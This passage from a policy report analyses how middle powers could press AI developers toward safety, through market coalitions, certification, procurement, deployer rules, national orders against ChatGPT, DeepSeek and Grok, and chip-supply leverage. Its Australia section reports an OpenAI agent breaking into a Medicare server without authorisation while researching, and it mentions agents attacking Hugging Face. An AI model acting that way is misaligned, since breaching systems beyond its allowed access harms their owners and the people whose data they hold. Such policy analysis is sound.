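Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr proposed a coalition of this kind in a commentary for Project Syndicate. According to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), they want middle powers to make access to their combined markets conditional on agreed safety requirements, including testing before deployment and independent audits. They name India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's member states as possible members. These governments would also share testing facilities and a common system for monitoring and reporting incidents, and would have a joint agenda ready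 for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

The audits are important to the proposal because they would make it harder to comply in form only. Membership is the weaker part, since India and Japan stayed out of even the September call, which asked for far less. The EU would probably be pivotal because the others would have trouble replacing its market. It already has a law, so the first practical step might be for Brazil or South Korea to accept the EU's tests as sufficient for their own markets. LaForge and Orr cite nuclear safety, pandemic preparedness and climate policy as precedents for collective action. Climate policy is an odd choice, since governments set their own targets under the Paris Agreement and face no penalty for missing them.

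### Certifying countries instead of companies

Aviation offers a better precedent, and Trager and colleagues had already based a proposal on it in 2023. An International AI Organization would certify jurisdictions by checking whether each country had written agreed minimum standards into its law and could reliably enforce them. Each country's own regulator would oversee its companies, so an American developer would not have to show its secrets to an international inspector. Two of the paper's twelve authors worked at Microsoft, which has an interest in how such inspections work.

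Under the proposal, members would ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also stop exporting specialised chips and other inputs to those jurisdictions. To keep its certificate, each member would have to write these bans into its own law after some lead time. This requirement is meant to solve a common problem with sanctions, where every government would like the others to bear the cost, because a member that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk losing its own access to the group. Members would then have to coordinate to stop enforcing the rules, rather than to start, as is usual.

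In the aviation model, national authorities enforce international standards. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each state supervises its airlines and publishes the results, but it does not ground airlines. The US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from flying to the United States if that country's supervision falls short. China and the EU have related policies. An airline that wants to serve the world's most lucrative routes therefore needs its home government to meet at least some ICAO standards. Enforcement is easy because a plane must land at an airport, where officials can see which country it came from.

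States also enforce shipping rules by controlling access to their ports. The International Maritime Organization audits its member states but, like ICAO, has no power to punish them. Port authorities can detain ships from a non-compliant country or refuse them entry. Ships from compliant countries may also face inspections and delays if they have called at a non-compliant country's ports. Each day of delay costs the shipowner money, so even an inspection that finds nothing is a penalty. The United States and China are both members of the organisation, and the United States pushed for its port-security rules after the attacks of September 2001.

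Trager and colleagues also draw on the rules against money laundering. The G7 founded the Financial Action Task Force in 1989, with the United States as a founding member, and China joined in 2007. The task force examines whether a country has the right laws and whether they achieve eleven defined outcomes, and it publishes lists of countries with serious weaknesses. Banks elsewhere then treat clients from those countries as risky, which makes moving money slower and more expensive before any government has imposed a sanction. Most of a listed country's foreign trade passes through these banks, so it can hardly ignore them.

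In all three systems, the leading states were among the enforcers, and the countries that faced exclusion were mostly smaller ones whose airlines, ships or banks needed access to larger markets. Middle powers would instead have to exclude the products of the United States or China. Barring American AI would deprive their own hospitals, banks and ministries of tools they use every day, whereas American travellers would lose a few flights if Washington barred a small country's airlines.

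Trager and colleagues designed the scheme for a different situation. They presumed that the advanced AI states would already be regulating their developers and that the leading regulators would start the process. Three years later, LaForge and Orr complain that the United States has taken no meaningful regulatory action. GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary of the plan, says that it could begin with "just a few major players". Japan, Brazil and the EU probably would not be major enough without any country that is home to a frontier developer.

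The import ban would also be hard to apply. A customs officer cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a gearbox, whereas officials can see where a plane came from. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. A ban limited to the models themselves and the online services built on them would be easier to enforce, but it would not cover most of the trade that was supposed to give the scheme its leverage.

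Jurisdictional certification could still stop third countries from becoming havens, because a developer that moved its training to a country with lax rules would lose access to the members' markets. This would be more useful if the United States tightened its own law, since American federal law currently gives developers little reason to leave.

Middle powers might do better to certify companies rather than countries. Trager and colleagues describe how the Forest Stewardship Council does this for timber. More than forty organisations audit forestry companies against its standards, and another body audits those organisations. Certified wood can sell for a higher price, and no government has to approve the scheme. An AI developer could likewise earn a certificate even if its home government opposed the idea. But auditors would then need access to the company, a requirement that certifying countries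 was designed to avoid, and the developer could refuse.

Even so, there is some evidence that trade provisions make agreements more effective. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study of international treaties by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, and report that agreements with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their intended effects. The declarations on AI since 2023 have had no trade component.

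### Governments as customers

A government that hesitates to close its whole market can start by setting conditions on the AI it buys. It usually needs no new statute to do so, and the contract can give it rights that the law does not, such as access to test results or notice of serious incidents. If the supplier breaks the terms, the government can end the contract or decline to renew it.

According to Schwab and colleagues, Leicht distinguishes two kinds of procurement condition. A government can specify the evidence a supplier must produce, wherever the model comes from, as Japan's 2026 guideline does. Or it can favour domestic suppliers, which he regards as a first step towards protectionism that would leave middle powers with worse technology. None of the instruments in the twenty jurisdictions favours domestic suppliers. Doing so would achieve little for safety, since a government that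 buys only from local companies gives up its influence over foreign ones.

Procurement is a weak lever because governments make up only a small part of the market. In the invented example, if governments accounted for a fifth of the profit in each market, all four together could offer the developer 1.5. That is enough to obtain documents that cost 0.5, but not a safety programme that costs 5. Joint purchasing would help only if the governments wanted the same evidence. Hacker and colleagues suggest that states could gain negotiating power by building up their demand as buyers, but they too call the return uncertain.

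A developer can also confine its promises to the product it sells to governments. Developers already offer special versions for public authorities, with their own security and conditions of use. A contract that requires tests on "the system supplied" may therefore not cover the version everybody else uses. A ministry that wants wider effects should ask for evidence about the underlying model. The supplier may well agree if it has already produced that evidence for the EU.

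### Regulating the businesses that deploy models

Most organisations that use AI in a middle power are based there, even if the model comes from California. Hacker and colleagues call such countries "deployer states" and argue that it is much easier for them to regulate these organisations than to regulate the developers. A deployer here is a business that adapts an existing model for a particular use, such as reading X-rays or answering bank customers.

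They argue that a Chilean authority has jurisdiction over a Chilean bank, so it can inspect and fine the bank without help from abroad. They also expect many competitors in the market for applications, because adapting a model costs far less than training one. A company that obeys the rules will then want the authority to act against rivals that do not, and it may sue those rivals itself if the law allows. The authority may also find it easier to hire people who understand the technology, since it would not be bidding against a handful of very rich developers.

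All this depends on competition. If two or three companies came to dominate medical AI in a country, they might share an interest in lenient enforcement, as large platforms do. Hacker and colleagues therefore advise states to prevent concentration first. That will be difficult if the developers sell applications directly to the public, as they already do with chatbots and coding agents. The authority then has no local business between the developer and the user to regulate.

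Schwab and colleagues found that the binding AI duties that exist in middle powers mostly fall on deployers, purchasers, platforms and supervised firms such as banks. A central bank can add AI to its ordinary inspections without creating a new agency. But these duties are often vague in scope. Of the five financial-sector instruments in the study, only one, from the central bank of the United Arab Emirates, defines which AI systems it covers.

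Rules for deployers can put indirect pressure on developers. Suppose Chile allowed banks to use a model for loan decisions only if they had the results of certain safety tests. Each bank would have to ask the developer for those results, and the developer would lose sales if it refused. Hacker and colleagues add that deployers have reasons to want developers regulated, because they would get safer products and share liability if something went wrong. Several hundred banks in ten countries that all need the same document have much more bargaining power over OpenAI than a single bank in Santiago, which has almost none. OpenAI would also have to write the document only once.

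This works best for risks that arise in use, such as biased loan decisions or wrong diagnoses. A hospital can restrict what a model does on its premises, but not how a stranger uses the same model elsewhere. The hospital also has no influence over an agent that escapes during the developer's tests. Hacker and colleagues accept that deployers cannot deal with every risk, and that developers will remain difficult for these states to regulate.

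For those remaining risks, they recommend that states form coalitions in international standards bodies. Each national body usually has one vote and the discussion is technical, so a small country may have more influence there than by passing a law that claims to apply abroad. The EU's AI Act gives such standards legal weight, and none exists yet for general-purpose models, so states can still influence one.

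Equal votes do not give states equal influence over the text, however. Trager and colleagues note that most of the expertise needed to write AI standards is in a few private organisations, largely the companies the standards would bind. Kenya and Chile could outvote the United States on a testing standard, but they would probably be voting on a draft that engineers from Google or OpenAI had helped write.

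## Orders against particular AI products

If an AI product breaks an ordinary law, a regulator can act against it without waiting for a common standard or for allies. Authorities in Italy, Indonesia, Malaysia and the United Kingdom have each done so, and some of the companies made changes within weeks. The authorities relied on rules about privacy, obscene content and online platforms, none of which require a developer to test a frontier model.

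### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

On 30 March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the company to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It used Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR, which lets a national regulator limit or ban such processing. The Garante's president issued the order alone as an urgent measure, and the board ratified it nine days later, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). OpenAI had twenty days to report what it had done to comply. It blocked ChatGPT in Italy and offered to cooperate, as the European Audiovisual Observatory recounts.

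The regulator then gave OpenAI a list of measures and offered to suspend the ban if the company adopted them by 30 April (the Garante's *ChatGPT*). OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data, let people object to the use of their data for training, and ask users their age. It did enough to reopen the service on 28 April. Anyone could read the new privacy notice, and people across Europe gained a way to object, but only Italian users got a button to confirm their age. OpenAI could do all this without changing the model. The ban produced these changes long before the Garante issued its final decision in November 2024, nineteen months after the order.

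The same article of the GDPR was much less effective against DeepSeek. In January 2025 the regulator asked the two Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot how they used data. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante (2025) called the reply "entirely unsatisfactory", ordered them on 30 January to stop processing Italian users' data, and opened an investigation.

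Italy's data protection authority also asked the government to block the app, according to Silicon UK's *Italy Blocks DeepSeek Over Data Concerns*. datenschutz notizen's *Italian Data Protection Authority bans DeepSeek for Italian market* reports that it warned of administrative and criminal sanctions. Those sanctions are hard to apply to a company with no Italian office. OpenAI had wanted to return to Italy and negotiated, whereas DeepSeek disputed that the regulator had any authority over it.

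### Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok

Grok is SpaceXAI's chatbot and is also built into X, Elon Musk's social network. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could have Grok turn a photograph of a real person into an image of that person undressed. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites a figure from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that at least 23,000 of the resulting images showed child sexual abuse.

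Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia did the same the next day. They were the first two countries to do so, according to DW. xAI had already restricted its image tools to paying users (Nangoy, 2026, *Indonesia becomes first country to block xAI tool Grok*), but this did not satisfy either government.

The Indonesian minister relied on Article 9 of a 2020 regulation on private operators of electronic systems, according to Perpustakaan DPR, the library of Indonesia's parliament. ANTARA, the state news agency, says the regulation gives the government broad power to restrict platforms that fail to moderate prohibited content. The ministry also summoned X to explain what technical measures would prevent further abuse.

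Malaysia's Communications and Multimedia Commission regulates online content under a 1998 act. It suspended Grok and appointed solicitors to start legal proceedings, but did not specify what these would involve (The Sun Malaysia's *Malaysia lifts suspension on Musk’s Grok chatbot* (2026)). The commission had received only 17 complaints about Grok by 22 January, but it had little need for more because the images were circulating in public.

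In mid-January X announced two limits on Grok. The chatbot would no longer edit photographs to show real people in revealing clothing, a restriction that covered all users everywhere, including paying subscribers, according to The Star's *MCMC restores Grok access to users in Malaysia effective today* (2026). X would also block users from generating such images, but only in countries where doing so was illegal.

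It is hard to say how much the two blocks contributed. The United Kingdom had opened an investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced another on 14 January. X may have been more worried about those authorities, or about advertisers, than about losing Grok's users in Indonesia and Malaysia.

Malaysia restored access to Grok on 23 January, twelve days after blocking it. Officials had met X's representatives two days earlier, and the commission cited X's own confirmation that the safeguards were in place (Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026)). Indonesia began restoring access around 1 February, after X Corp sent the minister a written commitment. ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions* and VOI's *X Corp Agree to Comply with Indonesian Law, Komdigi Normalizes Grok* both describe the restoration as conditional,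 and the ministry said it could review the decision at any time.

The safeguards did not fully work. Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*. A government that accepts a company's word may restore access before the company has fixed the problem.

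### The slower cases in the United Kingdom and the EU

Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened its investigation under the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content and protect users from it. Before it can penalise a company, Ofcom must gather evidence, issue a provisional decision and consider the company's reply. It audited X in February and March using its own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation. By 14 October, nine months after opening the case, Ofcom had not issued a provisional decision.

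The Act covers X, where users share images with each other, but Ofcom could not investigate how people created illegal images in the separate Grok app. Ofcom reports that, after discussions with the regulator, SpaceXAI still stopped people from using the app to generate images of real people in revealing attire. The company later stopped anyone with a UK internet address from generating or viewing pornography with the app's image tool, and barred the app's "companion" chatbots from sexually explicit conversations with British users. X also closed a loophole that had let accounts without a verified age see pornography.

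SpaceXAI thus changed a product that Ofcom had no clear power to regulate. The company may have expected Parliament to grant that power, or wanted better relations with Ofcom while the case against X was open. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes* notes that Ofcom called X's January changes a "welcome development" but continued its investigation.

The European Commission opened a case against X in January 2026 under the Digital Services Act. RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* explains that the Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, including the spread of illegal content. The case had no outcome by 3 December. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had filed assessed Grok. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She argues that X should have included Grok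 because it is either part of X's service or a related system. Frontier safety reports could have the same gap if developers can choose which of their models to cover.

### Australia and the Medicare breach

The Australian case involved a model that nobody outside OpenAI could use. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. The agent was researching medical spending. After failing to reach non-public data at another health agency, it found a way to run commands on the Medicare server without a password. OpenAI said the agent read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file, but that there was no evidence it had accessed patient records.

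Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of messages tabled in parliament on 23 November. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August but did not tell Australia until 10 September, 83 days after the breach happened. It emailed a public inbox for security tips, where nobody noticed the message for about a day and a half. Staff took the portal offline on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach four days later.

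Officials at first considered the breach low-impact and without regulatory implications, according to a ministerial submission of 18 September. The security chief of Services Australia, which runs Medicare, planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. Such requests are common while engineers repair a flaw, but this one is somewhat at odds with the government's later complaint about OpenAI's silence.

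The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed the breach on 24 September and said he had expressed "extreme concern" to Sam Altman. A Senate inquiry then asked the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to appear (Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI* (2026)). On 6 October, after Altman declined to attend, a different parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, in Sydney.

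According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), Kwon apologised and said OpenAI would notify affected parties immediately, review tests by its agents back to November 2025, and monitor the training of new models more closely. These changes apply to the whole company, but Australia deserves only part of the credit, because OpenAI had started looking for past incidents after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July and had announced deadlines for publishing them before Albanese spoke.

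None of this was an order against OpenAI. The government set up a taskforce and began examining whether the breach had violated Australian law. It plans AI safety legislation for 2027 and is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which OpenAI told the committee it would welcome.

### The cases compared

| Case | Legal basis | Action or demand | Company's response | Where the change applied |
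|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy (March–April 2023) | GDPR, Article 58(2)(f) | Stop processing data; adopt privacy measures | Withdrew, then returned with changes in four weeks | Notice everywhere; right to object across Europe; age button in Italy |
| DeepSeek, Italy (January 2025) | GDPR, Article 58(2)(f) | Explain use of data, then stop processing it | Denied that EU law applied | It offered no change |
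| Grok, Indonesia (January–February 2026) | Ministerial Regulation 5 of 2020 | Block; present technical safeguards | Limited image tools and gave a written commitment | Editing limit everywhere; generation limit where illegal |
| Grok, Malaysia (11–23 January 2026) | Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 | Block; add safeguards | Confirmed that safeguards were in place | Same as for Indonesia |
| X and Grok, UK (from January 2026) | Online Safety Act 2023 | Investigation of X; informal pressure over the Grok app | Fixed age checks; restricted the app | Later pornography limits on Grok in the UK only |
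| X and Grok, EU (from January 2026) | Digital Services Act | Investigation of risk assessment | No outcome by 3 December | None tied to the case so far |
| OpenAI agent, Australia (from September 2026) | Unsettled; review under way | Explanation and testimony | Apology, faster notice, wider review | Across the company |

Indonesia, Malaysia and the Garante in its ChatGPT case got quick results under similar conditions. The problems were easy to see, since Grok's images were on a public network and anyone could check whether ChatGPT had an adequate privacy notice, and existing law applied to them. The company could comply cheaply with a filter, a form or a notice, and the authority could interrupt the service before the company had exhausted its legal arguments. In such cases compliance costs the company less than staying out of the market, even if the market is fairly small.

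These conditions were not sufficient with DeepSeek, which did not want access badly enough to accept Italian authority. SpaceXAI's concessions in the United Kingdom show that a quick block is not always necessary. The sample is small and biased towards famous cases, so the success rate of such orders is unknown.

### Dangerous capabilities, hidden results and internal models

A dangerous capability, such as helping to design a pathogen, leaves no public evidence before someone uses it. Regulators will not find thousands of examples on a social network, so they need tests, which officials in most countries have no legal power to demand. The remedy may also be expensive. A developer can add a filter quickly, but Grok's filters still let prohibited images through, and a similar failure rate would be unacceptable for a model that could help build weapons. Delaying or retraining the model would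 cost much more than adding a filter.

Hidden test results are a more promising target because a regulator can act on a refusal to answer. The Garante restricted DeepSeek without having to prove what it did with Italians' data, because the companies' inadequate reply was enough to justify urgent action. A government could likewise suspend a product if its developer did not supply test results within twenty days, but it would need a law entitling it to those results, as the EU has. A developer could still avoid suspension by supplying false results, unless somebody could check the tests.

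Models used only inside a company are the hardest case. The Australian authorities learned of the Medicare breach only after OpenAI reported it. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed they might otherwise never have discovered it. Laws against computer intrusion often require intent, and OpenAI says the agent's conduct was an accident. There was also no product to block. Australia could have suspended ChatGPT as a punishment, but that would not have stopped an agent running on OpenAI's own computers, and Australians would have lost a service that had not caused the breach.

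OpenAI readily promised to notify victims faster because notices cost very little. Finding and preventing such incidents costs more, and the company said it was spending over $500,000 a day to examine about 50 petabytes of data with around 7,000 dedicated processors. Public anger in Australia may have helped secure the notices, but it is much less likely to sustain spending on that scale by itself.

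### What a national order cannot reach

Users can evade a national block by routing their traffic through another country. They can evade SpaceXAI's British restrictions the same way, because those depend on a user's internet address. A block also protects people only from users in their own country. Someone in Brazil could still have used Grok to digitally undress a Malaysian woman while Malaysia was blocking it. X's worldwide limit on editing therefore mattered more to potential victims than either national block.

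Small providers are harder to pressure than Musk's companies. An EU ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images, including "nudification" apps, took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*). A day later, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU (NewsIreland.EU, *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online*, 2026), though one day is too soon to judge the ban. The Commission has at least started with companies it can reach, asking Apple, Google and Meta what they are doing to keep such apps off their services (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026).

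No order can recall an open-weight model, one whose trained files anyone can download. Italy restricted DeepSeek's chatbot, but D'Ottavio notes in *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing* that the underlying model is open-source. An Italian company can run a copy on its own computers without sending any data to China. Running the model locally largely removes the privacy problem behind the order, but it would not remove a dangerous capability, since every copy would have it.

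All these authorities acted after the harm had begun. Late action against Grok was still useful because a filter could prevent new images, though it could not remove copies already in circulation. Late action would be much less useful against a model that helped someone release a pathogen, because the first misuse could be catastrophic.

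## Leverage from chips, equipment, data centres and capital

A developer that uses a model only internally escapes market rules and orders against products, but it still needs chips to train the model. Making those chips depends on suppliers in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. A government that can block deliveries from one of these suppliers could affect a model before its training begins, wherever the developer is.

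### From the lithography machine to the finished chip

Companies such as Nvidia design AI chips in the United States, but most of the manufacturing happens elsewhere. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares steps in the AI supply chain using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which sums the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and US authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. The use of frontier models scores only about 1,150 and cloud computing 1,410, while the steps before them score far higher.

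The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, so that market scores 10,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) uses these machines to make chips that other companies design. Its share of contract chipmaking reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). South Korea's Samsung had 5.9% and China's SMIC had 5.4%, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). These figures include chips for phones and cars, and TSMC's share of advanced AI chips is probably higher.

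An AI chip also needs advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its memory. Akimitsu finds that one firm does close to 90% of this work. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech and Its Implications* (2026) describes TSMC as central to advanced packaging.

Three firms supply essentially all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) used in AI chips: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Akimitsu's concentration score for this market is 4,174, which implies that the largest of the three firms has between about 45% and 57% of the market.

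Japan's strength is in chipmaking materials, which several of its companies supply. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) names Shin-Etsu and SUMCO as major suppliers of silicon wafers. It also lists JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and Shin-Etsu as important makers of photoresists, the light-sensitive chemicals that chipmakers use to print circuits. Japan could therefore cut off supplies only if its government restricted several competing firms.

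The timings below are rough estimates based on how factories and developers use each input.

| What a government could withhold | Who holds it | Who loses it first | When developers would feel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New EUV machines | Netherlands: ASML, the only maker | Chip factories in East Asia and the US | After a year or more |
| Parts and servicing for installed machines | Netherlands: ASML | The same factories | Within months |
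| Wafers and photoresists | Japan: several major suppliers | Chip factories in most countries | Once factories use up their stocks |
| Chip manufacture | Taiwan: TSMC, 72.5% of contract chipmaking | Chip designers such as Nvidia | Within months |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea: two of the three suppliers | Chip designers | Within months, though Micron could replace some of it |
| Data-centre sites and power | Gulf and Nordic states, among others | Cloud companies | At once, until they move the work |
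| New investment | Sovereign funds in the Gulf, Singapore and Norway | Developers | When they next raise money |

### How fast an embargo would work

An embargo limits how much compute a developer can add, but the chips it already has keep running. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer has 100 units of compute and adds 10 a month. South Korea then stops all memory exports, chipmakers have three months of memory in stock, and no other supplier can replace the lost exports. The developer reaches 130 units and stays there. After a year, it has 41% less compute than the 220 units it would have had without the embargo, but still 30% more than when the embargo began, and it can continue training models.

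If the Netherlands instead stops delivering new machines, chipmakers can keep making chips with the ones they have. The developer still gets its 10 units a month and has 220 after a year. It gets fewer units than it otherwise would only if chipmakers had planned to expand production. If they had planned to supply 15 units a month in the second year, the developer would have 340 units at the end of that year instead of 400. Stopping deliveries would therefore have little effect on a model due for release next spring.

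Installed machines need spare parts and specialist engineers, so stopping their servicing would work faster. American legislators already treat servicing as a way to pressure China. IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026) reports that the MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would restrict the servicing of ASML's older machines for Chinese customers and sales of its "immersion" systems, which use deep ultraviolet light.

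Raising prices would put little pressure on developers. Akimitsu points out that each of these inputs makes up only a small share of the final product's cost, so even a large price increase barely changes what the buyer pays. South Korea therefore could not get developers to test their models by taxing memory exports. It would have to stop or at least delay deliveries, and its own companies would immediately lose sales.

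A government might prefer to attach a safety rule to an export licence. The Netherlands could let ASML ship a machine only if the resulting chips go to developers that publish test results. But ASML sells to TSMC, TSMC makes chips for Nvidia, Nvidia sells them to Microsoft, and Microsoft may rent them to OpenAI. All four contracts would have to include the condition, and TSMC cannot know which developer will rent a particular chip. The condition might be easier to apply to Google, which designs some of its own chips and trains its own models.

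### Washington's hold over the same suppliers

None of these suppliers is independent of the United States. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech and Its Implications* describes a mutual dependence in which American chip designers and cloud companies need Asian factories and memory, those factories need foreign equipment and materials, and the equipment makers need specialised parts from several countries. ASML gets its EUV light source from a subsidiary in San Diego and licensed technology that American national laboratories had helped to develop.

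American law also gives Washington power over ASML's sales. Brookings notes that the Commerce Department's "foreign direct product" rules cover some chipmaking equipment made abroad with American technology. Under such rules, Washington can forbid ASML, a Dutch company, to sell a machine made in the Netherlands to a Chinese customer. Washington cannot force ASML to sell to anyone, but it could withhold American parts if the Netherlands used ASML's exports to put pressure on American developers. ASML would then have trouble building machines for any customer.

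Export controls on chipmaking equipment have so far followed American policy. After American pressure, the Netherlands has blocked exports of EUV machines to China since 2019. The Netherlands and Japan tightened controls on other equipment in 2023, a few months after the United States did. Both governments have denied technology to Chinese companies at Washington's request, but neither has denied it to American companies.

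The Netherlands is also reluctant to go further against China. IO+ reports that the Netherlands and France strongly oppose the MATCH Act. ASML earns only 1% of its revenue in Europe, and its EUV machines go almost exclusively to the United States and East Asia. If the Dutch government considers losing some Chinese sales too costly, it would find cutting off TSMC much harder. ASML belongs to a coalition of European companies that wants less stringent regulation, so it is unlikely to volunteer its machines as a means of enforcing stricter rules.

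An embargo also gives every buyer a reason to find another supplier, and it could become less effective if buyers develop substitutes. The Tribune reports that sales at SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, rose 20% in one quarter of 2026 despite years of export controls. Much of that growth may come from ordinary chips, so it is weak evidence that China is developing substitutes for AI chips.

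*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that the states that control chip exports could use that control to discourage unsafe and insecure AI development. But the United States is one of those states, so the argument applies best to developers in countries outside the group.

Brookings advises middle powers not to use their suppliers as leverage at all, because doing so would invite a confrontation they should avoid. It recommends that both sides acknowledge their dependence on each other and act with restraint. This seems sensible as a defence against American coercion. South Korea can credibly warn that a trade war would interrupt memory supplies to Nvidia, because that might happen whatever Seoul intended, but a threat to stop those supplies over a missing safety report would be much less credible.

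China has been more willing to use such a chokepoint. Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration* recounts that China banned exports of gallium and germanium to the United States in December 2024 in retaliation for American chip restrictions, and puts China's share of processing, apparently of rare earths, at around 90%. China has suspended a set of later controls on rare earths and battery materials until 10 January 2027. But China has a huge home market and, unlike South Korea and Japan, does not rely on American troops for its defence.

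### Data-centre sites and shareholdings

The Gulf states offer developers money, land and energy, and the Nordic countries offer hydropower and a cold climate. OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi in 2025. A government that hosts a data centre has jurisdiction over it and can cut its power within minutes, so this form of leverage works faster than any other.

Epoch AI's figures imply that all the countries outside the United States and China together account for only about 18% of the compute delivered since 2022. If Norway, for example, closed a data centre, the owner could move urgent work to another country and build its next site there. The company would lose more if it had recently finished an expensive campus, because it cannot move the building or the power lines. But the chips lose much of their value within a few years, and the host country would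 need American permission to import the next generation.

Brookings describes a similar dependence in Japan. Noetra, a Japanese project to develop models for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips. The chips will be in Japan but will remain exposed to American jurisdiction. A state that seized the chips in a foreign company's data centre would probably receive no more from Nvidia.

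Hosting data centres is more useful for finding out what a developer does. A host state could make a building permit conditional on the operator reporting its largest customers and unusually large training runs. The state would learn only about work on its own territory, and a developer could train its most sensitive models at home, but the condition would be a small burden on the operator.

Local opposition can also affect a project. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines protested against a planned American-led AI hub about the size of 3,000 football fields. If protesters stop such a project, the developer can still build in another country.

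Shareholdings give states a less public form of influence. Abu Dhabi's MGX has invested in OpenAI, and the sovereign funds of Qatar and Singapore have invested in Anthropic. Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns shares in the listed parent companies of several developers. These are minority stakes, and at Meta and Google's parent company, the founders have special shares that let them outvote all other shareholders.

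A fund has more influence over an AI developer when the developer wants new capital than when the fund sells its shares in protest, because another investor pays for those shares and the developer loses no money. The fund could make a new investment conditional on outside testing. The developer might then choose a less demanding investor, though several funds acting together would be harder to replace.

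The clearest recent example of a large stake in an AI developer is held by a company, ASML, rather than a state. IO+ reports that ASML spent €1.3 billion in 2025 to become the largest shareholder in Mistral AI, and another €400 million in September 2026 to keep its stake at around 11%. A shareholder that large can expect management to listen. But Mistral is not a frontier developer, and ASML wants a European AI supplier rather than a stricter safety policy.

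### A coalition to deter superintelligence

The most ambitious plan to combine these levers comes from Conjecture, an AI company in London, and the campaign group ControlAI. They want middle powers to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They argue that the first country to automate AI research could gain a lead that no other country would ever close. Middle powers could then only attach themselves to a superpower and hope it respected their independence, a strategy the two groups call the "Vassal's Wager".

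Under the plan, middle powers would sign a binding agreement without waiting for the United States or China. It would take effect once the signatories had at least 20% of the world's GDP and at least 20% of its population. Before that, a government could show that it was willing to join without bearing the costs of a coalition too weak to succeed. After that, the pressure would increase in stages:

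1. Members would restrict exports of AI-related hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them.
2. If a country crossed an agreed red line in AI research, all members would apply the penalty set for that line at the same time. Penalties would rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation.
3. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as an imminent armed attack and claim a right to self-defence.

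A country could avoid these measures by joining a verification system that would stop all its members from developing superintelligence. The proposal cites the chemical and nuclear weapons treaties as precedents for the trade restrictions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would also keep narrowly targeted airstrikes available as a last resort.

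The thresholds for the coalition's size do not fit its purpose very well. The EU, Japan, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Canada and Australia together have well over 20% of the world's GDP but only about 9% of its population, so the coalition would need India or several other very populous countries. Yet it could take effect without the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan or Taiwan, and would then have almost no chips or chipmaking machines to withhold.

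Leicht calls the plan "admirably honest" about what it would take to change frontier development from outside, but he thinks it could not work. He argues that it requires full commitment, leaves no way to back out, and greatly rewards defection. Suppose the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea all stop deliveries. If South Korea then resumes, it regains its sales, and Washington has every reason to reward it. The other two have lost revenue and gained nothing, and if they also retreat, nobody will believe their next threat. Leicht accepts that countries with a strong position in the chip supply chain have real leverage, but he calls using it "economically suicidal".

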